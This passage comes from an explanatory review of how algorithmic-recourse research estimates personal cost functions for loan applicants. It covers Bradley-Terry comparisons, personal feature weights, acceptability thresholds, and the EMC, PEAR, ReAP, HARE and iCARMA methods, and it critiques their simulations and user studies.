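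The proof compares the two plans above under two sets of ease values. In the first set, loan amount has an ease of 10, address 3, income 2 and age 1. In the second, the values are 10, 9, 8 and 1, so the features keep the same order.

| Probability | Ease 10, 3, 2, 1 | Ease 10, 9, 8, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount easier than address | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Loan amount easier than income | 0.83 | 0.56 |
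| Age easier than address | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Age easier than income | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Average: first plan easier than second | 0.55 | 0.32 |

People with the first set of values will more often choose the smaller loan and the wait, while people with the second set will more often choose the move and the pay rise, so you can't tell which plan to recommend from the ranking alone.

The averaging rule in this proof is questionable. It doesn't account for how many changes a plan requires, so a plan with three equally hard changes has a 50% chance of being chosen over a plan with only one of them. It also lets one easy change make up for a very hard one. If effort is instead the inverse of ease, and efforts add up, the first set of values gives an effort of 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for the smaller loan and the wait, and 0.33 + 0.5 = 0.83 for the move and the pay rise. Adding efforts therefore makes the second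 plan easier, whereas the averaging rule makes the first plan easier.

The theorem also holds without the averaging rule. Suppose the efforts for the four features are 1, 2, 3 and 10. The plan that changes the first and last features costs 11, and the plan that changes the middle two costs 5. If the efforts are instead 1, 8, 9 and 10, the same plans cost 11 and 17. The features rank the same in both cases, so here too the ranking doesn't determine which plan costs less.

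### Splitting a choice into feature comparisons

The Bradley-Terry model needs comparisons between features, so Rawal and Lakkaraju split each choice between plans into feature comparisons. If an applicant prefers plan $R_1$ to plan $R_2$, they record every feature in $R_1$ as easier to change than every feature in $R_2$. In their simulation of this step, each comparison has a weight of $1/(mn)$, where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of features in the two plans, so every choice has the same total weight regardless of the plans' length.

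Suppose the 28-year-old chooses the smaller loan and the wait. The data then contain four results, each with a weight of a quarter: loan amount beat address, loan amount beat income, age beat address, and age beat income. The last two may well be wrong, because the applicant may have accepted the wait only to get the smaller loan.

With many choices, such errors partly cancel, because age will also turn up in plans that people reject, but the estimated gaps between features are still too small. Suppose the ease values are again 10, 3, 2 and 1, and a survey shows people all three ways of setting two of the features against the other two, equally often. Suppose also that people choose with the probabilities in the formula. The loan amount and address are on opposite sides in two of the three pairings. The plan with the loan amount wins 55% of the time in one and 69% in the other, so in the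 data the loan amount beats address 62% of the time, when the correct figure is 77%.

The same thing happens to every pair. After a very large number of choices, the fitted ease values would be about 2.6, 1.6, 1.3 and 1. The order is right, but changing age looks only 2.6 times as hard as changing the loan amount, instead of ten times. This undoes much of the benefit of having numbers, since the theorem shows that the order alone is not enough. Longer plans make the problem worse. If the features differ little and the survey draws its plans at random, the gaps between scores shrink to about half their true size when each plan changes two features, and about a sixth when each changes six.

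### The simulations

Rawal and Lakkaraju ran four simulations of comparisons between single features, using 5 to 20 features. They drew each feature's score at random between 0 and 1, generated comparisons from the scores, fitted the model and measured the mean squared error between the fitted and original scores. They report that the method recovers the scores efficiently. In another simulation, they compared whole plans that each changed two to six of 20 features, and used the formula to determine which plan was easier. They conclude that these choices are enough to learn the cost of each feature, but leave a mathematical proof to future work.

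The simulations are easier than a real survey would be, because the two plans in a pair always changed the same number of features and had none in common. They therefore could not test whether ignoring a plan's length causes problems. Real plans also often overlap. If one plan is a smaller loan and another is a smaller loan plus a year's wait, the first is clearly easier, but removing the shared feature leaves that plan with no features, so the formula cannot compare the two.

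Keeping scores between 0 and 1 also means that even the easiest feature beats the hardest at most 73% of the time, whereas in the proof the loan amount beats age 91% of the time. A small error is unimpressive over such a narrow range, because giving every feature a score of 0.5, without looking at any data, would produce a mean squared error of about 0.083.

The most serious limitation is that the simulations generated every choice from a formula. They can test whether the fitting works if people choose as the formula predicts, but not whether people choose that way.

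### Adding up the scores in a plan

People who rate players from team results face the same problem with credit. Huang, Lin and Weng (2008), in *Ranking Individuals by Group Comparisons*, point out that counting a player's wins ignores their teammates' abilities, so weak players on a winning team get as much credit as strong ones. They studied a world championship in bridge, in which two partnerships from one country play against two from another. The team U.S.A.2 came second in the qualifying round, and a simple method that gave each partnership its team's share of the points ranked one of the team's partnerships 25th out of 69. Four methods that accounted for the other partnerships at the table ranked it between 65th and 67th.

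One of their models gives each team the sum of its members' scores and compares the sums. Applied to recourse plans, with $\beta_f$ as the difficulty score of feature $f$, it becomes

$$P(R_1 \text{ harder than } R_2) = \frac{e^{T_1}}{e^{T_1} + e^{T_2}}, \qquad T_k = \sum_{f \in R_k} \beta_f$$

This model fits each choice as a whole, so it does not have to credit age with a win that was due to the loan amount. Huang and colleagues prove that the choices determine a single best set of scores only if the teams (here, the plans) vary enough in their members. For example, if every plan that changes income also changes savings, no number of choices can separate their scores. They also prove that, with a small penalty on extreme scores, there is always a single best set and their algorithm finds it.

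Their model could also determine the additive constant that AReS leaves undetermined. In the example with cards, savings and income, fixing the constant took an expert's judgement about amounts. Under this model, it would be enough to know what share of people find a plan that changes cards and savings harder than one that changes income. A survey can be used to estimate the constant only if it includes pairs of plans that change different numbers of features, because the constant cancels out when both plans change the same number. Rawal and Lakkaraju's simulation with whole plans had no such pairs.

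Neither theorem shows that people judge a plan by adding up the difficulty of its parts. Adding up the scores did not predict bridge matches well either. Huang and colleagues fitted their models to 162 matches and predicted the other 69, repeating this with 50 random splits. All the methods did little better than guessing at picking the winner, and the new models did no better than the simple one. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the schedule, in which any two teams met only once. A recourse survey can avoid this weakness because the researchers choose the pairs and can show each feature in many different combinations.

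### Weights set by researchers

In the pilot study by Choudhury and colleagues, the 20 online workers picked the plan with the shorter unweighted $\ell_1$ distance 63.81% of the time, and the plan favoured by the researchers' own fixed feature weights 36.29% of the time. (The published figures add up to slightly more than 100%.) The number of changed features matched the workers' choices 69.51% of the time, somewhat more often than distance did.

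Plain distance matched 63.81% of people's choices, which the researchers treat as evidence against it because random choices between two plans would match half the time. Tominaga and colleagues had already cast doubt on distance in a larger study of 362 people. But the pilot is stronger evidence against the fixed weights, which did worse than no weights. Guessing which features are hard to change can make a cost function less accurate.

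### A separate model for each person

The main study had 41 participants, who each did two video interviews of about an hour. The researchers created 100,000 artificial loan applications with five features: income, credit score, loan amount, education and type of employment. A scoring rule approved half of them. The researchers then trained a decision tree, a model made of a series of simple tests, to imitate the rule. The tree agreed with the rule on 99.15% of the applications held back for testing. They found plans by searching for other branches of the tree that led to approval, and discarded implausible plans, such as those that required a lower income.

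In the first interview, each participant imagined being refused in 25 scenarios. In each one, they chose which of two plans they would be more willing to act on and explained why. One plan had the shorter unweighted distance, and the other had the shorter distance under a common set of weights derived from the pilot. The researchers split each choice into comparisons between features, as Rawal and Lakkaraju had proposed, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model for each participant.

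The second interview included 15 scenarios that tested the personal weights. One plan again had the shorter plain distance, and the other had the shorter distance under the participant's own weights. Participants chose the plan fitted to their own weights in about 493 of 615 choices (80.2%). Of the 41 participants, 31 chose it in at least 70% of their scenarios, and only two chose the plain-distance plan in most of theirs.

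This is good evidence that the fitted weights captured something stable about each person, because the researchers estimated them from one set of choices and tested them on another. Personal weights also did much better than common ones, although the comparison isn't direct because the scenarios were different. In the first interview, most participants chose the plans favoured by the common weights only 40% to 60% of the time. A stronger test would have offered each participant a choice between a plan fitted to their own weights and one fitted to somebody else's.

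The study also didn't compare the personal weights with simpler measures of people's preferences, such as the rankings or scores that Budde and colleagues collect. A participant could have ranked the five features in a minute, and that ranking might have predicted many of the same choices. The theorem shows that a ranking is sometimes not enough, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real people and plans.

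The researchers recruited people they could easily reach, through student mailing lists at a US public university, personal contacts and social media. None of the participants was trying to get the loan in question. A student who has never negotiated a pay rise has to guess how hard it would be, and can make the same guess in both interviews. Highly consistent answers can therefore still be wrong about the effort.

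The artificial applications may also have made some changes look unusually hard. The researchers wanted credit scores to average about 700, but the distribution they describe averages about 480 when scaled to the range from 300 to 850. If they used that distribution, many of the imaginary applicants had very poor credit.

Participants also said which plan they would be more willing to act on, which is not quite the same as which would take less effort. Some explained their choices by long-term benefits, such as the usefulness of a better credit score. Reflecting these preferences in the costs may help a lender decide what to recommend, since people are more likely to follow a plan they like, but it is a problem for an auditor comparing the burdens on two groups. If one group likes the idea of earning more and the other is indifferent to it, the estimated cost of a pay rise will be lower for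 the first group even if both have to work equally hard for it.

### From scores to usable weights

The method in the researchers' appendix for turning the fitted scores into feature weights cannot work as described. A high score means that the person is willing to change the feature, so the researchers took the negative of each score as the feature's cost. They then normalised the costs to add up to 1.

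They fitted the scores with a bell-curve prior centred on zero. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) proves that scores fitted with this prior always add up to zero. The negated scores therefore also add up to zero, so dividing them by their total to make them add up to 1 would mean dividing by zero. Unless all the scores are equal, some of the costs are also negative, as they are when AReS scores add up to zero.

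The researchers must have taken some further step to get positive weights, but the appendix doesn't describe it. Two obvious options are to subtract the lowest cost from all of them, or to raise $e$ to the power of each cost. Either way, the results can then be divided by their total. With invented scores for the study's five features, the two options give these weights:

| Feature | Fitted score | Negated score | Weight after subtracting the lowest | Weight after raising $e$ to the power |
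|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Income | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Credit score | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Employment type | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Education | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

Most of the weights are similar, but subtraction gives the loan amount a weight of zero. Suppose one plan cuts the loan by half of the feature's range and another raises income by a fifth of its range. With subtraction, the plans cost 0 and 0.02, so cutting the loan is better. With powers of $e$, they cost 0.029 and 0.019, so raising income is better. The 80.2% result holds for whatever weights the researchers used, but other researchers cannot reproduce those weights from the appendix.

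Scores and weights also treat the size of a change differently. The fitting counts only which features a plan changes, but the weighted distance multiplies each weight by the size of the change. Suppose the plans in the first interview typically raised income by a tenth of its range and cut the loan by half of its range, and a participant found these changes equally hard. The two features would get equal weights, but income would need five times the loan's weight for the two changes to cost the same. The weights therefore depend partly on how large the changes were in the plans the researchers showed.

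Small surveys add some uncertainty, but Fageot and colleagues also prove that, with this prior, one extra comparison can change the scores by only a limited amount. So a participant who misread one of the 25 scenarios would not have ruined their model. *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) reports that Bradley-Terry methods did best among those it tested, but only when language models supplied many more comparisons.

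### Limits on what people will accept

A weighted distance assumes that any change becomes acceptable if the alternatives are bad enough. The second interview tested this assumption with nine further scenarios. After a participant chose a plan, the interviewer made its change larger step by step and left the other plan as it was. For instance, if the participant had chosen to raise their income from \$5,000 to \$5,500 instead of borrowing less, the interviewer asked about \$6,000, then \$6,500, and so on. This continued until the participant switched to the other plan or rejected both. If the participant switched, the interviewer then made the other plan harder in the same way.

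The researchers call the largest change a person will accept in a feature that person's acceptability threshold. It works as a hard constraint. The participant who refused any plan with a credit score above 780, for example, had such a threshold.

Only some of the answers need a threshold to explain them. Suppose Ana gives income a weight of 2 and the loan amount a weight of 1. Her £6,000 pay rise costs 0.12 and borrowing £3,000 less costs 0.15, so she chooses the pay rise. If the interviewer increases the pay rise to £8,000, its cost becomes 0.16 and she switches to the smaller loan, even though she has no threshold. But a weighted distance cannot explain why someone would reject both plans, and participants often gave practical reasons for their limits.

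The same interview tested whether people prefer round numbers, such as an income of \$5,500 instead of \$5,257.29. They chose the rounded plan 50.64% of the time. Rounding sometimes made the change larger and sometimes smaller, so people who always took the smaller change could also have produced an even split. Their explanations fit this, since they mentioned how easy or useful a change would be, not how neat the number looked.

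From these results, the researchers built the Acceptability and Weighted Proximity model, or AWP, which predicts a choice in two stages. It first removes every plan that exceeds one of the person's thresholds. From the rest, it picks the plan with the lowest weighted distance. With $w_i$ as the person's weight for feature $i$, $M_i$ as the feature's range and $\alpha_i$ as the person's threshold, the prediction is the plan $x'$ that solves

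$$\min_{x'} \sum_i w_i \frac{|x'_i - x_i|}{M_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad |x'_i - x_i| \le \alpha_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

Participants saw 369 threshold scenarios in total. The researchers tested AWP only on the 32 in which both plans were acceptable, because otherwise there is no real choice left for the second stage. AWP predicted 27 of the 32 choices correctly (84.4%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 93%, so AWP may be no more accurate than personal weights alone, which achieved 80.2%.

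The test also covers only the second stage. The weights came from the first interview, but the researchers used the participants' answers in these same scenarios to decide which plans were acceptable. They acknowledge that the result may partly reflect overfitting, where a model fits the data that suggested it better than it would fit new data. A proper test would first ask people for their limits and then predict their choices in new scenarios.

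The 337 scenarios left out of the test (91% of the total) may matter more than the 32 in it. In each of those 337, at most one of the two plans was acceptable, so the person's limits determined the outcome regardless of the weights. If real applicants are similar, asking them for their limits could improve recommendations more than estimating their weights precisely. The researchers suggest that a lender could ask applicants for these limits, since applicants know their own starting point. The finding also makes the 80.2% result harder to interpret. Participants in those 15 scenarios had to pick one of the two plans, so some of their choices may show only which of two unacceptable plans they disliked less.

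## Costs that differ from person to person: EMC, PEAR and later methods

Choudhury and colleagues needed 25 choices from each of their 41 participants to estimate personal weights. A lender that has just refused someone doesn't have these answers. It can guess what people's costs might look like and offer plans that suit many of them, or it can ask the applicant a few well-chosen questions. Researchers have built methods of both kinds but tested them almost entirely on simulated applicants.

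### Offering several plans at once

The guessing method comes from Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users with Uncertain Cost Functions*. Each person has their own cost function, which gives every change in a feature a cost between 0 (no effort) and 1 (as hard as possible), or infinity if that person cannot make the change. The cost of a plan is the sum over its changes. Someone who receives a set of plans $S$ needs only one good one, so what counts is the lowest cost in the set. Expected Minimum Cost, or EMC, averages that lowest cost over $M$ randomly generated cost functions:

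$$\text{EMC}(S) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \min_{x' \in S} \text{cost}_m(x, x')$$

Suppose Ana and another applicant, Ben, have identical profiles. Ana could easily borrow less but is unlikely to get a pay rise. Ben's manager has offered him a promotion, but he needs the full loan.

| Plan | Ana's cost | Ben's cost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller loan | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Pay rise | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
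| More savings | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

If the lender sends everyone with this profile a single plan, saving more has the lowest average cost. If it sends two, the best pair does not include saving more. The smaller loan and the pay rise together have an EMC of 0.2, compared with 0.35 when saving more is paired with either of them.

The method has to simulate people like Ana and Ben. For each simulated person, it picks a random set of changeable features and gives them random preference scores that add up to 1. The cost of each change is a random mixture of the percentile shift and the number of steps, multiplied by 1 minus the feature's preference score. Someone who can change only one feature has a score of 1 for it, so the cost of changing it is practically zero. The people with the fewest options can therefore appear to have the lowest costs.

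A search program called COLS then makes small changes to the plans and swaps in a new one only when that lowers the EMC of the set.

### Where EMC's gain comes from

Yadav and colleagues tested EMC on COMPAS and on Adult, a set of US census records in which the favourable outcome is an income above \$50,000. Each method supplied ten plans per person. A simulated person counted as satisfied if at least one plan had a cost below 1, and as covered if they could carry out at least one plan.

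| Data and method | Satisfied | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, Ustun and colleagues' method | 49.9% | 56.9% |
| Adult, EMC | 75.8% | 79.2% |
| COMPAS, Ustun and colleagues' method | 65.8% | 66.6% |
| COMPAS, EMC | 83.7% | 83.7% |

On Adult, EMC raised the share of people satisfied by 25.89 percentage points, the largest gain in the paper. Coverage rose by 22.35 points, so most of the gain came from offering more people at least one plan that avoided features they could not change, and much less came from finer differences in cost.

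The test favours EMC because the same procedure generated both the simulated people's hidden cost functions and the cost functions EMC used to choose plans. EMC did almost as well when it assumed that costs depended only on percentiles while the simulated people's costs depended only on steps, or the reverse. But the method for generating preference scores stayed the same.

In one small study with human participants, three undergraduate research assistants each played the parts of 100 simulated people. The majority preferred the EMC plans in 57% of cases and those from Ustun and colleagues' method in 25%. The assistants worked from preference scores that the researchers gave them, so their choices show that the plans fit those scores but don't show whether the scores resemble anyone's real preferences.

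The fairness result has a similar limitation. On Adult, EMC satisfied 76.5% of simulated women and 76.8% of simulated men, compared with 53.8% and 47.4% for Ustun and colleagues' method. Yadav and colleagues conclude that EMC is usually fairer, but they generated women's and men's preferences in the same way, so the test could not detect a gap caused by their different circumstances. *INSPIRE* (Yadav, Hase and Bansal, 2024), a later version of the work, also reports greater fairness and a gain of up to 25.9%, again with simulated cost functions.

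### One round of questions in PEAR

In *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2024), De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues object that people can properly compare only a few options at a time, and that even a large set may not contain a good one for them. (Yadav and colleagues found that three plans gave most of the benefit of ten.) De Toni and colleagues' method, PEAR, has a person choose between plans and learns from each choice.

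Suppose a new applicant, Cara, has the same profile as Ana and Ben. Before asking her anything, the lender thinks she is equally likely to have Ana's costs or Ben's. These starting probabilities are called the prior. PEAR's prior is a mixture of six bell curves over the feature weights, so it covers many more possibilities.

Next, PEAR picks a set of two to four plans to show Cara. It picks the set with the highest expected utility of selection, which is the expected value of the plan she would choose. If people always choose the plan with the lowest cost, this is EMC with the sign reversed. The best pair to ask Cara about is therefore the smaller loan and the pay rise, the same pair that EMC would offer. Asking someone to choose between plans that suit different kinds of people also reveals more about that person's costs.

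PEAR allows for some inconsistency in her answer. The probability that she picks plan $I$ from the set $O$ is

$$P(I) = \frac{e^{-\lambda C(I)}}{\sum_{J \in O} e^{-\lambda C(J)}}$$

where $C$ is her cost and a larger $\lambda$ means more consistent choices. With two plans, this is the Bradley-Terry model applied to whole plans. If $\lambda$ is 2, someone with Ana's costs picks the smaller loan about 80% of the time, and someone with Ben's costs about 20% of the time.

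Cara picks the smaller loan. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, gives the new probability that her costs are like Ana's:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

The expected cost of the smaller loan is now 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34, compared with 0.50 for more savings and 0.76 for the pay rise. More savings had the lowest expected cost before the question, so one answer has changed the recommendation from more savings to the smaller loan.

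PEAR bases its next question on where Cara would be after the first step of the plan she picked, so that it can learn about the costs of later steps. After the last question, it searches for a plan from her real starting point, using the average of the weights that remain plausible.

### When one change makes another easier

A qualification can make it easier to get a pay rise. PEAR represents this by letting the cost of changing feature $k$ depend on the present values of other features, which it calls the parents of $k$:

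$$C(a_k, s) = w_k \left| s'_k - s_k \right| + \sum_{j \in \text{parents}(k)} w_{jk}\, s_j$$

Here $s$ is the person's profile just before the change and $s'_k$ is the new value of feature $k$. Suppose a pay rise costs 1 point per £1,000 and a qualification costs 2 points. The qualification is a feature that changes from 0 to 1, and its weight on the cost of a pay rise is −3. A £6,000 pay rise alone costs 6. Getting the qualification first makes the total 2 + (6 − 3) = 5, while getting it afterwards makes it 6 + 2 = 8. The total therefore depends on the order of the changes, and making two changes can cost less than making only one of them.

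The discount is the same for any size of pay rise, so after the qualification a £1,000 rise would cost 1 − 3 = −2. De Toni and colleagues define costs as never negative, so the weights need limits that the formula doesn't include.

These links connect costs, whereas the causal models of Karimi and colleagues connect the features themselves. In PEAR, the qualification makes a pay rise easier to get but doesn't itself raise income. De Toni and colleagues argue that this makes the model easier to learn, because applicants can say whether a degree would help them get a pay rise, while the effect of degrees on incomes is hard to establish. Someone still has to choose which features to link, and the researchers did this by hand in the experiments.

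### How much PEAR's questions help

De Toni and colleagues tested PEAR on simulated people, using profiles from Adult and from Give Me Some Credit, a set of borrowers' records. Asking ten questions removed between 55% and 91% of the difference in cost between the plan PEAR would recommend without questions and the person's ideal plan. The best results came from error-free answers with four plans per question, and the worst from inconsistent answers with two.

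Removing half of the avoidable cost doesn't halve the total, although the paper describes this as plans that are at least 50% cheaper. PEAR builds on FARE, which asks no questions, and comparing the two gives a better idea of the saving. PEAR's average cost was 49% lower than FARE's on Adult and 38% lower on Give Me Some Credit, and it found plans for slightly more people. For people with the lowest scores from the lender's model, who need the largest changes, the reductions were 31% and 18%.

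CSCF, which also works without asking people questions, came close to PEAR's average costs, but it found plans for only 78% of people on Adult and 57% on Give Me Some Credit, compared with 100% and 89% for PEAR. As with AReS and GLOBE-CE, leaving out more people makes a method's average cost look better.

Most of PEAR's advantage doesn't depend on the links between costs. When De Toni and colleagues removed all of these links from PEAR's formula, its average cost rose by 18% on Adult and 6% on Give Me Some Credit.

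The prior may be a bigger problem. If it describes a small group badly, PEAR will learn the costs of that group's members more slowly. De Toni and colleagues suggest asking more questions in such cases, but that would mean more work for people whom the data already represent poorly.

### Narrowing the possibilities without a causal graph

PEAR needs a graph of which features affect the cost of changing others, and lenders rarely have one. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2024), in *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation*, instead put the links into a matrix $A$, a table of numbers with a row and a column for each feature:

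$$\text{cost}(x, x') = (x' - x)^\top A\, (x' - x), \qquad \text{for example } A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The numbers on the diagonal act as feature weights, and the off-diagonal numbers make two changes cost more or less together than separately. If the two features in the example are income and savings, raising either alone by one unit costs 1, and raising both by one unit each costs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The matrix cannot represent the order of the changes, and like most distances it gives the same cost when every change is reversed.

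Their method, ReAP, keeps a set of possible matrices without assigning them probabilities. If Cara prefers the smaller loan to the pay rise, ReAP discards every matrix that makes the smaller loan clearly more costly. To choose each question, it finds the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the remaining set, then looks for two plans whose costs are nearly equal at that centre, so that either answer should remove a large part of the set. Finally, ReAP recommends a plan based on the central matrix, or one that keeps the cost low even under the worst remaining matrix.

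A mistaken answer can do more harm in ReAP, where it can permanently rule out the person's true costs, than in PEAR, where it only makes them seem less likely. Nguyen and colleagues describe a version of ReAP that tolerates some share of mistakes, but standard software cannot solve it. Five or ten answers also leave many cost matrices possible, since a matrix for ten features contains 55 separate numbers.

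They simulated people by generating random matrices. After five questions, ReAP's average cost was 20% lower than that of FACE, which asks no questions, on the German credit data, 32% lower on the bank data and 5% lower on the student data.

They also compared ReAP with their own implementation of PEAR, using ten questions. The average costs were almost the same on Adult (1.76 for ReAP and 1.78 for PEAR), and ReAP's was lower on Give Me Some Credit (0.81 compared with 0.96). But every simulated person in this test had the same true cost function, the plain $\ell_1$ distance. A method that minimised that distance without asking any questions would have done at least as well, so this is a poor test of how well either method learns personal costs.

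### Comparing whole profiles in HARE

In *HARE* (Kancheti, Vigneswaran and colleagues, 2025), a person compares two complete profiles at a time and keeps the better one, so the method needs no formula for personal costs. HARE then creates new profiles near the chosen one, moves each as close to the person's present profile as the lender's model allows, and repeats the process. It can start from the output of any recourse method.

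Their main argument for whole profiles is that people's general preferences can mislead. Suppose an applicant has an income of 100 and a credit score of 20, in arbitrary units, and says she would rather change her income. A method that follows this preference may tell her to raise her income to 150. But raising her credit score to 25 would also be enough, and she might prefer that if she saw both options.

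HARE's simulated people have hidden ideal profiles instead of costs. Each person's profile is chosen at random from those that the model would only just accept, and the person picks whichever option is closer to it. On Adult, starting from Wachter and colleagues' method, ten questions reduced the average distance to the ideal profile from 0.93 to 0.69. Thirty questions in a single round did no better, but splitting them into five rounds reduced the distance to 0.58.

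A recommendation can be close to a person's ideal and still be hard to achieve. One simulated 54-year-old worked 35 hours a week and ideally wanted to work 2 hours and make about \$17,000 in capital gains. HARE's recommendation was 20.5 hours and about \$12,500 in gains. Kancheti and colleagues call this more practical than the original advice to work 41.7 hours with gains of about \$6,900, but few people can choose to make \$12,500 from investments.

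### Asking about limits before the search

Budde and colleagues object that methods like PEAR may start with plans that a person cannot carry out. They would instead have people fill in a short form before the search, stating their limits and ranking or scoring the difficulty of changes.

The search then has to turn these answers into feature weights. For a feature with rank $s$, where 1 is the easiest and $s_{\max}$ the hardest, the formula amounts to

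$$w = w_{\min} + (w_{\max} - w_{\min}) \left( \frac{s - 1}{s_{\max} - 1} \right)^{\alpha}$$

The researchers choose $\alpha$, and their choice can change the recommendation. Suppose Ana ranks credit cards as easiest to change, followed by savings, loan amount and income. Suppose also that the weights run from 1 to 7. Multiplying the $\ell_1$ costs of her four single-feature plans by these weights gives the following results.

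| Plan | $\ell_1$ cost | Weighted cost, $\alpha = 1$ | Weighted cost, $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards from 5 to 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Savings from £2,000 to £5,000 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Loan from £10,000 to £7,000 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Income from £40,000 to £46,000 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Ana would be told to close three cards in one case and to save £3,000 in the other, although her answers are the same. Budde and colleagues use a different distance, but it has the same problem.

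They tested the form with randomly generated answers, not real applicants. To produce plans quickly, they trained a neural network, iCARMA, which took about ten minutes on the artificial loan data, while the exact search took more than two hours. When iCARMA took rankings into account (with $\alpha = 1$), the share of people whose plans changed their hardest feature fell from 85% to 3%. But the share whose new profile was at least as typical of the data as their old one also fell, from 89% to 53%. The exact search accepted only such typical profiles, which probably explains why rankings changed its plans much less.

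Hard limits create a similar trade-off. When each person could change only two features, the exact search found a plan for 54% of people and iCARMA for 99%. However, only 48% of people got a typical profile from iCARMA, so many of its extra plans may be unrealistic. On Give Me Some Credit, which has real borrowers' profiles, iCARMA found a plan for 88% of people without random limits and 75% with them.

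### Whether people have a reason to misreport

Budde and colleagues assume that applicants will answer truthfully, because they have to carry out the plan themselves. If Ana falsely says she cannot borrow less, she gains nothing and may get a harder plan.

This argument works if the form can express Ana's costs exactly, the search finds the best plan, and nobody uses her answers for anything else. A ranking can't express her costs exactly. Suppose saving is only 1.2 times as hard for her as closing cards, so the savings plan costs her 0.15 × 1.2 = 0.18 and the card plan 0.30. With $\alpha = 1$, her truthful ranking leads to the card plan. If she falsely ranks savings as easiest, the weighted costs become 0.15 for savings and 0.90 for cards, and she gets the savings plan, which is easier for her. She is unlikely to predict this, but she could discover it by filling in the form twice.

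An applicant may also want to hide from the lender that she can't increase her income, for fear of being seen as a greater risk. Budde and colleagues suggest that governments could help people who have no workable plan, but note that people might then exaggerate their limits to get help. De Toni and colleagues warn that people could also manipulate PEAR's recommendations by answering strategically.

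Mistakes may be more common than lies. For example, someone who marks a feature as impossible to change when it is only difficult may rule out their only plan.

### Whether the questions are worth the trouble

The methods ask for very different amounts of work.

| Method | What the applicant does |
|---|---|
| EMC | Reads up to ten plans and picks one |
| PEAR | Makes up to ten choices among two to four plans |
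| ReAP | Makes five to ten choices between two plans |
| HARE | Makes 10 to 30 choices between two profiles |
| iCARMA | Marks, ranks or scores each feature once |

Kancheti and colleagues report that an earlier method, HIP-CORE, requires 300 or more numerical ratings, far more than even thirty choices. Making ten choices might take 15 minutes, while carrying out a plan can take months. If PEAR's smallest average saving over FARE, 18%, held for real applicants, answering the questions would easily be worth their time.

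The difficulty of each question matters more than the number of questions. HARE's profiles on Adult have 13 features, and a person has to imagine reaching two such profiles before choosing between them. Marking the features one cannot change is much simpler, and EMC's results suggest it could bring much of the benefit, since most of EMC's gain came from avoiding impossible changes. Yadav and colleagues' method already accepts an optional list of these features. Budde and colleagues suggest starting with limits and rankings, then asking about specific plans.

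Even a short list can reveal private information, so the privacy objection of Barocas and colleagues still applies. De Toni and colleagues give the example of a refused applicant who cannot cut their monthly spending because a recent illness left them with high medical bills. Marking spending as impossible to change would spare this person useless advice, but it could lead the lender to ask why.

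## Tests of cost functions on people and on language models

Simulations cannot show whether people find low-cost plans easier, but tests with real people are rare. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Domnich, Välja and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 100 studies on counterfactual methods, of which only 21% included an evaluation by users and only 7% used such an evaluation to compare methods.

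### A car loan with a hidden rule

In the summer of 2023, Tominaga and colleagues recruited 362 workers in Japan who were interested in a car loan, had no existing loans and earned less than ¥10 million a year. The participants imagined asking for a two-year loan equal to a third of their annual income. They submitted their own profiles, with 16 features such as job position, working hours, education and use of LinkedIn. Two weeks later they learned that an AI system had refused them the loan.

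The "AI system" was a fixed rule that refused any loan larger than a quarter of the applicant's income, so nobody could pass. Someone earning ¥4.5 million would have asked for ¥1.5 million, which required an income of ¥6 million.

The researchers made the plans from 4,057 profiles they had collected earlier. For each participant, they picked five people who earned a third more than the participant, and presented the differences between each person's profile and the participant's as a plan. One of the five plans had the fewest changes ($\ell_0$), one had the shortest $\ell_1$ distance, and the researchers chose the other three at random. The plans had between one and 14 changes. The researchers dropped 72 of the 1,810 ratings because the participant had said at least one of the changes was impossible for them, which left 1,738.

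None of the plans mentioned income, although the hidden rule used only income. Tominaga and colleagues left it out because it would otherwise have appeared in every plan, and they wanted some plans to change only one feature, with a variety of features across those plans. A participant might therefore read that the lender would have approved the loan if they had teleworked for two to four hours a day instead of zero to two, when that change would have made no difference under the hidden rule.

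### Accepting an explanation and carrying out a plan

Participants used a seven-point scale to rate whether each plan was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and whether they would carry it out to get the loan. The two ratings can easily differ. For example, a junior employee may agree that a company president is a safer borrower but not intend to become one to get a loan.

The researchers fitted a flexible curve to each set of answers, allowing for some people giving higher ratings than others. Acceptance of the explanation had no detectable relationship with either distance (p = 1.00 for $\ell_0$ and 0.35 for $\ell_1$). Willingness to act had a clear relationship with both. It was highest for the smallest changes, fell as the changes grew, and then stayed roughly level.

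The participants' comments help explain the first result. The person who read the teleworking plan wrote "Almost same" and gave it the lowest rating for acceptance. Another, told to go from junior college to university, asked "That's it?" By contrast, a participant whose plan had ten changes, including a rise from employee to president, gave it the highest rating because the two careers were so different. Another found a long list acceptable because it made them realise how much they lacked.

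People who doubted the small changes were right, since none of those changes was the reason for the refusal. An explanation that proposes small changes might be more convincing if the lender's model depended on the listed features. The result is therefore good evidence that a small distance alone does not make an explanation believable, but weaker evidence that distance never affects acceptance.

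### Willingness and effort

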